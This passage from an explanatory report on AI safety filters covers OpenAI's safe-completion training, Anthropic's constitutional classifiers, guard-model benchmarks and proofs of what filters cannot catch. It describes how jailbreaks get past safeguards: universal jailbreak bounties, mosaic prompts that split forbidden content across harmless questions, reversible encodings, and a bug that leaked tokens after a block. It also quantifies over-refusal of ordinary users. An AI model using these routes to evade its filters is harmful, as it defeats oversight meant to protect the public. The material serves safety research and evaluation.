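The problem is greatest with dual-use questions, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A model that judges only the person's intent has to guess which it is. Yuan and colleagues instead train the model to judge whether its own answer is safe, and to help as much as it safely can. If someone asks how car thieves work, this kind of answer, which they call a safe completion, would give a broad overview of well-known techniques without instructions for breaking into a car.

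In the first stage of training, a reasoning model receives a request together with OpenAI's written safety policy for that topic, such as privacy or crime. It works through the policy and writes an answer, and a second model discards the unsafe answers. In the second stage, OpenAI trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The new model can answer directly, give a safe completion, or refuse and suggest something else.

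The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Two other models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is:

r = h × s

An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. A serious breach of the policy makes s zero, and then no amount of helpfulness earns a reward. With invented scores, four answers to the same dual-use question might compare like this:

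| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A general explanation and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The same explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The general explanation gets a much higher reward than the bare refusal, as OpenAI intended. But the fourth answer gets a slightly higher reward than the explanation, because the formula allows extra helpfulness to make up for a small safety breach. If the safety score for that answer were 0.7, its reward would drop to 0.56 and the model would learn to leave the detail out. The method therefore depends on how strictly the safety scorer grades borderline answers.

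Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new training on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT conversations. One comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The new version was safer on dual-use questions and about as safe on openly malicious ones, with a slight decline in the category that includes crime and weapons. In the other comparison, GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use questions 9 percentage points more often than o3, and to malicious ones 10 points more often. These two models also differed in many other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new training alone.

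A language model graded these answers, but people reached similar conclusions. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated GPT-5's and o3's answers to 2,000 requests, mostly on illicit subjects. They judged 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85 per cent of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56 per cent of the pairs and o3's in 32 per cent.

The reviewers still judged about one answer in ten unsafe. The requests were chosen for their sensitive subjects, so the rate would be far lower in everyday use. The unsafe answers also tended to be less serious than before. On questions related to biological hazards, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

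All seven researchers worked for OpenAI. The Journal's sources say employees kept finding problematic answers from the same model. Both accounts can be true, because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still give some dangerous answers, particularly when so many people use it. Some of the conversations may also predate GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025.

Judging each answer separately can also let a user get instructions in pieces, by asking first for an acceptable overview and then for one detail after another. Yuan and colleagues describe this tactic and hope that the penalty for usable detail will discourage the model from going along with it.

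Limiting detail would also have done little about most of the *Killer Apps* questions. A parent and an attacker would both need the same school map, and no safer version of it exists. OpenAI's policy addresses this by requiring the model to refuse even general information once a user has clearly expressed a wish to cause harm. A general assistant therefore needs to withhold weapon instructions from everyone and to consider the user's apparent intent before giving out ordinary information that only a few people would misuse.

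Later research has tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but changes the wording to include an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### What a refusal costs

Refusing often does the company little harm, since newspapers are unlikely to report that a chatbot declined to answer a nurse. But it hurts people with a good reason to ask. A hospital pharmacist may need the exact dose at which a medicine becomes toxic, and a researcher may need to know how a disease spreads. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets needs help at once.

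Safe completions serve some of these people better than others. The parent loses little, because the advice to call a poison centre matters more than a figure for the dangerous dose, which the centre can provide. The pharmacist doesn't get the detail they asked for. A company could give fuller answers to users whose professional credentials it has checked, but this takes effort and excludes people such as students and carers. Yuan and colleagues sort their results by the apparent intent of the question, not the user's occupation, so they don't show how often professionals go without an answer they need.

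Even a fairly accurate filter can turn away many more honest users than dangerous ones, because there are so many more of them. Suppose people send an assistant 100,000 questions about poisons, and ten of the senders intend to hurt somebody. A filter that stops 80 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the others would turn away eight of the ten, along with about 5,000 honest users, or 625 for each dangerous one.

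Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a flagged user means harm, D the extra damage that an answer would do in that person's hands, and C the cost of a refusal to an honest user. A refusal does more good than harm when:

p × D > (1 − p) × C

In the example, (1 − p) ÷ p is 625, so D would have to be more than 625 times as large as C. It almost certainly is for a weapon that could start an epidemic. The toxic dose of a common painkiller is printed in many reference books, so stating it may add very little damage, while refusing could delay treatment. A single refusal rate for everything "dangerous" would therefore be too low for some subjects and too high for others.

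The executives' reported concern for health researchers was reasonable in principle. It would justify answering more questions about treatments and outbreaks, but not giving step-by-step guides for making a poison.

### Whether a dangerous answer helps anyone do harm

D includes only the extra damage, so it is small if the user could find the same information in a library or couldn't put it into practice. Pearl cites Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group whose members reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. He suspects a good book on motocross would have been just as useful.

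Attackers in Las Vegas and Finland had also used chatbots beforehand. These cases show that some violent people consult chatbots, but not whether the attacks would have failed or never happened without the chatbots. To measure the effect of access to a model, researchers need to compare two similar groups of people, only one of which has access.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, which came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the procedures. The assessors didn't know which group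 had produced the work.

The tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers simplified some of them and supplied the equipment and materials. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with access to models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

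The safety classifiers were switched off, so this result doesn't show that filters kept participants from getting help. Other difficulties seem more important. The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in words.

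The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across the tasks, the share of people who reached the stage was larger in the group with models. In a later analysis of the combined data, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models lowered the chance, to 2.62.

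The trial makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely for beginners, but a moderate one remains quite possible. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed.

The trial also helps in interpreting the Journal's report, because experts can judge a written answer to be accurate without knowing whether a beginner could carry it out. In laboratory work, the trial found a wide gap between accurate instructions and what beginners could do with them. That is somewhat reassuring about biological weapons, but less so about poisons, the subject of most of the questions OpenAI found, because some poisons may require much less skill than producing a virus.

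The result also becomes less reassuring over time. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences and materials, and people are getting better at asking them for help. Experienced users might have benefited more even in 2025. Testing all of this again would require a new and expensive trial.

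The trial provides almost no guidance on household hazards. Its participants failed because the work was long and difficult, whereas a person needs no training to mix two cleaning products or serve undercooked food. People already have the materials at home, and one wrong sentence from a chatbot may be enough to cause harm. A missing warning can also cause harm, as with the cherry tomatoes.

Researchers could test this without anyone mixing or eating anything. They could show people recipes or cleaning advice from a chatbot, with and without a warning, and ask what they would do next. A recipe company could estimate its risk much better from the share of people who missed the hazard than from a trial in a virus laboratory.

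## Anthropic's trained classifiers and what they cost

Safe completions change how a model answers. A company can also place a separate safety classifier around the model, as Anthropic does with its assistant Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original filter, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Both papers deal with jailbreaks, which are ways of making a request that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject, because a person trying to make a weapon would need many answers. Outside testers attacked the filter, but Anthropic set the questions and graded the answers, so nearly all the results are its own.

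### From written rules to a trained filter

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and a company can't easily collect thousands of genuine requests for help with chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore has a language model write the examples, starting from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or producing restricted chemicals, but allow explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry.

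A model without safety training writes questions that fit each rule and answers them, and another model removes any refusals. The researchers then translate and rephrase the examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. The finished set contains the same forbidden idea in many wordings, along with harmless texts that use the same words. Chua and colleagues generated examples for their topic filter in a similar way, but labelled them by subject instead of danger.

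Finally, the researchers train an existing language model on these examples until it works as a classifier. Because the model has already learned from ordinary text how words relate to each other, it can recognise a hazard that the user describes without naming, which a denylist would miss. The extra training only has to teach it which content Anthropic prohibits.

Harmless training examples matter as much as harmful ones. When Sharma and colleagues included examples generated from the rules on allowed content, robustness improved by more than 40 per cent. A classifier trained on little harmless chemistry flags too much of it, so the company has to raise the threshold to avoid annoying users, which lets more attacks through. The researchers also reduced false alarms by adding what an earlier version had wrongly blocked to the allowed list and training again.

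### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The original system had two classifiers. One checked the user's message, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates after four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.30. The system stops at the third token, and the lower fourth estimate would make no difference. What counts is the highest estimate so far:

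mₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the estimate after token t. Training on m alone proved unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then influences what the classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it on a mixture:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × mₜ

They began with ω at 0, so that every token counted, and raised it steadily to 1.

The system can't take back words that the user has already read. The researchers tested this by cutting off the answers to 10,000 attacks at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them. In 117 cases (1.17 per cent), the visible part was already harmful.

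They also measured what each component contributed, using a sample of attacks from their human testing. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The starting figures are low partly because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the filter.

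### What thousands of hours of attacks showed

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which organises paid searches for security faults. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active over two months, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

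None of the 113 reports that testers submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. Testers did get some harmful information, and more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Refusing that much makes a filter hard to get past, but no company could sell a product that used it.

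The better-known figures come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, keeping only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. The classifiers cut the success rate against Claude from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on a different version, which is easy to miss because the paper's abstract mentions them close to the 0.38-point figure.

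The averages also don't show how often chemistry questions were refused or blocked. In 1,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6 per cent, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 per cent. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set, but 26.05 per cent in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the smaller ones couldn't interpret the difficult questions well enough.

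In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight successive levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least one level together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

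Anthropic points out that participants learned from its automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although it could normally have fixed weaknesses as people found them. Both points are fair, but a determined group would have more than a week.

One early attack in the prototype testing succeeded because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Amazon's Rufus had a similar fault when it showed products for a heist below its own refusal. In both cases the check worked but the surrounding software failed to act on it, so a company has to test the finished product as well as the filter.

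### Why Anthropic counted universal jailbreaks

Software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the contest focused on finding a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues defend the choice with a simple model of a long scientific task. They assume that a person with an unprotected chatbot completes each step with a probability of 95 per cent, and that this drops to 50 per cent when the answer has only half the detail. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker gets full answers for 60 per cent of the steps and half-detailed ones for the rest. The average chance per step is then:

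0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a task with N independent steps, the chance of completing all of them falls from 0.95ᴺ to 0.77ᴺ. With 50 steps, the chance falls by a factor of about 36,000, and the paper's simulation gives a median factor of about 100,000. The researchers stress that this is only an illustration. Real steps depend on each other, and a person who makes a mistake can ask again.

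The same formula gives a very different result for household hazards, such as mixing two cleaning products or serving raw prawns. These take only one step, so the chance falls only from 95 to 77 per cent. Willison's objection is therefore much stronger for a shop than for a company worried about weapons, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. A shop should count every dangerous answer its testers obtain, even if the method works only once.

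### What the second version changed

The original output classifier checked the answer without the question. Some answers look harmless alone but are plainly dangerous as a reply to the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which evaluates both together. A shop could use the same method to protect customers who mean no harm. For example, "melon balls" is an ordinary snack suggestion, but it is dangerous if the customer has said the child is 10 months old.

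Using a larger classifier to read both sides of the conversation raised the compute needed for filtering by half. The researchers reduced it by filtering in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't block anyone.

The final version makes the first stage cheaper still. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation (a) by a weight (w) learned in training and adds up the results:

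z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The constant b is also learned. A higher z means the text is more likely to be harmful. During training, the researchers averaged z over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the probe. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

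Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gave a conversation a score of 2 and the classifier gave it −3, the combined score would be −0.25. A system that blocks only positive scores would let the conversation continue, so the classifier would have corrected the probe's false alarm. In practice, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier. The two also tended to make different mistakes, which is necessary for layered filters to improve on each other's results.

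A shop that rents a model over the internet normally can't build such a probe, because the supplier doesn't provide the activations. It can still copy the two stages by running a cheap text classifier before a better one.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A "serious attack" here is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Computing cost, original = 100 | Serious attacks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
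|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The second version's clearest improvement is that it adds much less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of roughly 1 per cent for the final system, which agrees with the table, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent.

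The other gains are less certain. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87 per cent, comparing the new 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The estimate for serious attacks is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the original design's rate, the testers would have found three or four successes, so luck may explain part of the difference.

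No tester got the final system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version that runs two classifiers in stages.

### Why bleach and matches fall outside the filter

The published rules on chemical weapons cover the most dangerous chemicals listed in an international treaty and attempts to evade controls on buying them. Household bleach isn't on that list. The rules explicitly allow discussion of the composition of cleaning products, the chemistry of cooking and "making a sandwich". Under the rules, the classifier is also supposed to ignore some very harmful subjects, including homemade guns and bombs, because they aren't chemical weapons. Claude's safety training has to deal with those instead.

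The filter would therefore be working as intended if it passed the supermarket's aromatic water mix, the teddy bear's explanation of matches or a dip with raw egg. The current classifiers are similarly specific. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists four types for Opus 5 and 5.5: cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. A company that builds a recipe bot on Claude shouldn't expect them to check its recipes.

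Limiting what a classifier looks for helps keep false alarms low. A version of the 2025 system that covered all four kinds of weapon had a false alarm rate of about 1.74 per cent on real traffic, compared with the 0.38 points for chemical weapons alone.

A classifier with a broad target can block harmless questions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, because it considered Fable 5 capable of helping to develop a biological weapon. At launch, Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Fable 5 soon answered that question normally.

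In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes reduced biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. The 0.05 per cent in the earlier paper came from one set of rules and one threshold, so a shop can't assume its own trained classifier would do as well.

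The same method could cover hazards other than weapons. A recipe company could write rules that forbid non-food ingredients and undercooked shellfish, and generate examples from those rules. Hazards that depend on a missing warning or on who is eating would be harder to cover, because someone would have to know those facts and include them in the examples.

### Ten dangerous messages in a million

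As with the questions about poisons, honest users far outnumber dangerous ones, so false alarms can exceed true catches even at Anthropic's low rates. Suppose people send an assistant a million messages, ten of them dangerous, and the filter catches 95 per cent of those. These are illustrative numbers:

| | False alarm rate of 0.5% | False alarm rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages caught, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
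| Harmless messages blocked | About 5,000 | About 500 |
| Share of blocked messages that are dangerous | 0.19% | 1.9% |

If d is the share of dangerous messages, r the share of those that the filter catches and f the false alarm rate, the last row is:

Precision = d × r ÷ [d × r + (1 − d) × f]

Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its previous level means about 4,500 fewer people are wrongly refused. But more than 98 of every 100 blocked messages are still harmless, so a company shouldn't treat a block as proof of bad intent or close an account because of one.

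A shop that receives 10,000 messages a month with the same mix would get one dangerous message about every ten months. It would block about 50 harmless messages a month at the higher rate and five at the lower. An employee can quickly read five blocked conversations and correct the rules, but reading 50 takes much longer, and they may include several lost sales.

Accidental hazards are probably more common than attempts to make weapons. If one message in 1,000 involved a hazard that the customer hadn't noticed, the same filter would catch 950 of the 1,000 hazards in a million messages. It would also raise 500 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A shop needs to know roughly how often hazards occur in its own conversations before it can decide whether a filter is accurate enough.

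It can also make each false alarm less disruptive. A recipe bot that detects a possible problem could ask "Is everything on your list food?" or add a storage warning, which would delay a customer with a harmless request by only a few seconds. Blocking makes more sense when no acceptable answer exists.

Using two stages reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a first check that takes little compute flags 5 per cent of harmless messages, and a more accurate second check wrongly confirms 1 per cent of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 per cent. But if the checks catch 97 and 98 per cent of the dangerous messages that reach them, together they catch about 95 per cent.

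A company can also flag conversations without blocking them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses a conversation after answering, so a flag comes too late to stop the customer reading the answer. On Fable 5, the system found 78 per cent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the system blocked conversations, that rate would mean about 10,000 wrong refusals in a million conversations, but because it only flags them, false alarms only create work for reviewers.

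### Filters a small company can download

Small companies can download ready-made safety classifiers, often known as guard models, and run them on their own or rented computers. *TRACE* (2026) compares the features of several, including whether a company can add its own risk categories:

| Guard model | Year | Size in billions of parameters | Accepts custom categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 | No |
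| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | No |
| Nemotron Guard | 2025 | 8 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 | Yes |

The last column matters most to a recipe or toy company. Whether a fixed guard model covers accidental household harm depends on its list of categories and on how its developers labelled the training examples. A category for weapons or crime wouldn't normally cover unsafe food for a baby, and a broad name such as "dangerous content" doesn't show whether accidental harm is included. The company has to read the definitions and test the model on its own examples.

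*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured how often several older guard models and a group of general models made mistakes on the same test items:

| Model | False alarms per 1,000 harmless items | Misses per 1,000 harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38 | 502 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48 | 345 |
| WildGuard 7B | 131 | 109 |
| Aegis 7B | 187 | 167 |
| General models, average | 329 | 182 |

ShieldGemma raised the fewest false alarms but missed half of the harmful items. WildGuard missed far fewer but wrongly flagged more than three times as many harmless items. The general chatbot models missed more harmful items than WildGuard and raised more false alarms, so using one as the filter isn't necessarily a good way to save money.

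A shop shouldn't expect Llama Guard to block 48 of every 1,000 customers, because test collections often contain borderline cases and most customers ask about things like delivery times. Some guard models were also trained on data from the same tests, which may inflate their results. Because the figures are averages over several collections, they are a poor guide to any one hazard, such as unsafe leftovers.

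Tests by competitors call for even more caution. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which promotes a much smaller classifier, reports that IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 wrongly flagged 54.9 per cent of 532 items labelled safe. The paper's own classifier flagged 47.4 per cent of them, so neither would have been usable on that material. Granite Guardian was the better of the two at recognising plainly harmful requests.

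A single accuracy score can hide such differences. In *Exstill* (2026), the guard model Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one point of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. But in another test, Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8 per cent of the items, less than half as many as Qwen3Guard. A company choosing between them would need to know each model's miss rate and false-alarm rate.

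OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes closest to letting a company write its own constitution. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), the OpenAI model has no default policy, so the company must supply one. A recipe company could forbid any recipe with an ingredient not sold as food, require a warning for undercooked egg, and explicitly allow questions about cleaning up a spill. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) claims similar flexibility for its own filter, including rules that can differ between requests.

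Written instructions are quicker to set up than a trained classifier but may work less well. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the trained classifiers stopped more attacks than a larger Claude model with written instructions, cost less, and refused fewer ordinary users. These tests are only indirect evidence about gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained specifically to apply policies.

The company needs enough examples to measure whichever filter it chooses. If a filter makes no mistakes on n independent examples, its true error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it caught all 60 kitchen hazards in a test, its miss rate would probably be below 5 per cent. To show that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.5 per cent of ordinary customer messages, the company would need to test about 600 of them with no wrong blocks. Showing a rate below 0.05 per cent would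 take about 6,000.

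## Two proofs about what filters cannot catch

Even Anthropic's best filter makes some mistakes, and two papers argue mathematically that better engineering cannot eliminate mistakes on some kinds of request. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that try to judge what a text means. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters with less computing power than the model they protect. The proofs concern what a filter can guarantee, not how often real filters fail.

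### Predicting what a program will do

Glukhov and colleagues begin with models that read or write program code. Suppose a company sells smart ovens with a chatbot that writes programs to control them. The company wants a filter to block every program that would ever turn an oven to its maximum temperature and pass all the others.

Suppose the chatbot writes "run program X, and when X finishes, turn the oven to maximum", where X itself never touches the oven. The filter should block this text if X finishes and pass it if X runs forever. A filter that always got this right could be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which no program can do. If a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what is predicted, so the predictor would be wrong about that program.

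A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every possible input. By Rice's theorem, from 1953, it is undecidable whether a program has a given property of its input and output behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. A capable reader, such as a computer or a model with a code interpreter, can carry out the instructions in a text, so judging what the text means to that reader can require predicting what a program will do.

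Real computers have limited memory and real answers have limited length, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to them. They argue that it still points to a practical difficulty, and cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence. The conference version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), summarises the result as covering any judgment of text by its meaning, but the proof covers only programs. To judge a bean salad recipe, which has only a few steps, a filter needs information about kidney beans, and undecidability has no bearing on whether it has that information.

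Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state the limit more exactly in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the company's rule is decidable. For an undecidable rule, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that never misses a forbidden text also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. These errors may still be rare in practice, because a filter that misjudges one text in a trillion also misjudges infinitely many. Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum for the average error rate.

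They also show that a company can sometimes enforce a rule exactly by checking actions instead of text. The oven's own software can block any command from the program to heat above a set temperature, because it only has to recognise the command when it arrives, without predicting anything. Similarly, a shop can reliably stop its assistant from buying certain products, even if it can't reliably judge every conversation about them.

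### Text with a private meaning

The second argument in *LLM Censorship* also applies to short texts. Suppose two friends agree that "buy lemons" means "the surprise party is on Saturday". Everyone else sees a shopping note. A filter meant to keep the party secret can't determine whether to block the note without access to their agreement.

Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can rewrite its answer according to any reversible rule the user gives it. The user can then turn the answer back into the original, but the filter doesn't know the rule. The proof goes as follows:

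1. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others.
2. A reversible rule can then turn a forbidden text into a permitted one.
3. A user who knows the rule can recover the forbidden text, so the permitted text tells that user the same thing.
4. A filter that judges by meaning should therefore forbid the permitted text too, which contradicts the first step.

The only filters that avoid the contradiction permit everything or nothing.

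This seems to conflict with Amer and colleagues' proof that perfect filtering is possible when answers have a limited length, but the two papers define what is forbidden differently. Amer and colleagues start from a fixed set of forbidden texts, which a program could look up, whereas Glukhov and colleagues let the set depend on what the reader can decode.

The proof also assumes that the model rewrites its answer accurately and that the filter examines only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't strictly apply to a filter that examines the message and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Such a filter also receives the user's request for a disguised answer, though it might not interpret the request correctly.

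### A secret sauce in three answers

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument is about permitted answers that add up to a forbidden whole. They call questions that exploit this "mosaic prompts".

Suppose a restaurant's chatbot knows the recipe for the house sauce, and a filter blocks any answer that contains the recipe. In one conversation, a customer asks which ingredients are in the sauce, as someone with an allergy might. In a second, the customer asks in what order the cook adds them, and in a third, whether the sauce should simmer or boil. A waiter might give any of these answers, and the filter passes all three because none is a recipe. Together, they tell the customer how to make the sauce.

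Glukhov and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Here w is the forbidden whole, each e is a permitted piece, and S is the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. Six ingredients can be added in 720 different orders, so with three possible heat settings there are 720 × 3 = 2,160 possible methods, ignoring quantities. The answer about order reduces these to three, and the answer about heat reduces them to one. Each answer removed some of the uncertainty, though none revealed the recipe on its own.

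The customer has to supply S. That is easy for a sauce, because anyone who cooks knows what a recipe contains. Glukhov and colleagues point out that every forbidden text can also be built from the letters of the alphabet, which are permitted, but the letters are useless to someone who doesn't already know the text. For a beginner, complicated laboratory work is probably closer to the alphabet example than to the sauce, because a beginner may not know which questions to ask.

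A follow-up by some of the same researchers tried to measure how much information leaks out this way. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare how strongly a questioner believes the correct answer before the conversation (p₁) and after it (p₂):

Leakage = p₂ × log(p₂ ÷ p₁)

If the questioner's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.98 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the questioner still has little idea of the answer.

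The researchers had small AI models question a larger one about hazardous biology and chemistry, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 checked both sides of the conversation. Splitting up the questions leaked about twice as much biological information as a common jailbreak method (0.59 against 0.28 with one small model, and 0.95 against 0.43 with another) and triggered fewer flags. In chemistry, only one of the two differences was statistically significant. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it measured whether the questioner could pick the right option, which is much easier than carrying out a procedure.

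The same researchers propose a limit on the total leakage over a fixed number of questions. One way to enforce it is to return empty answers at random, more often when the real answer could reveal more. They prove that such limits also make the model less useful to honest users. In the restaurant example, a customer with a mustard allergy might get no reply when asking whether the sauce contains mustard. Amer and colleagues point out more generally that withholding permitted information can deprive people of a warning they need.

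### A filter that has less time than the model

A company usually wants its filter to be fast and cheap. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters that must decide quickly, after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length before it answers. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama Guard 4, for example, is far smaller than GPT-5. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the company could use the filter's model to answer customers, but the company would still need a way to make that model safe.

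Ball and colleagues' main theorem relies on this difference in computing power. It says that for any source of innocent messages with enough variety, there is a model and a second source of messages that can make the model produce harmful answers, and no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The filter has to accept nearly all the innocent messages, which rules out the trivial solution of blocking everything.

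The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, even for someone with many computers. The best-known version uses repeated squaring. Start with 2, square it ten times, and after each step keep only the remainder on division by 77:

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

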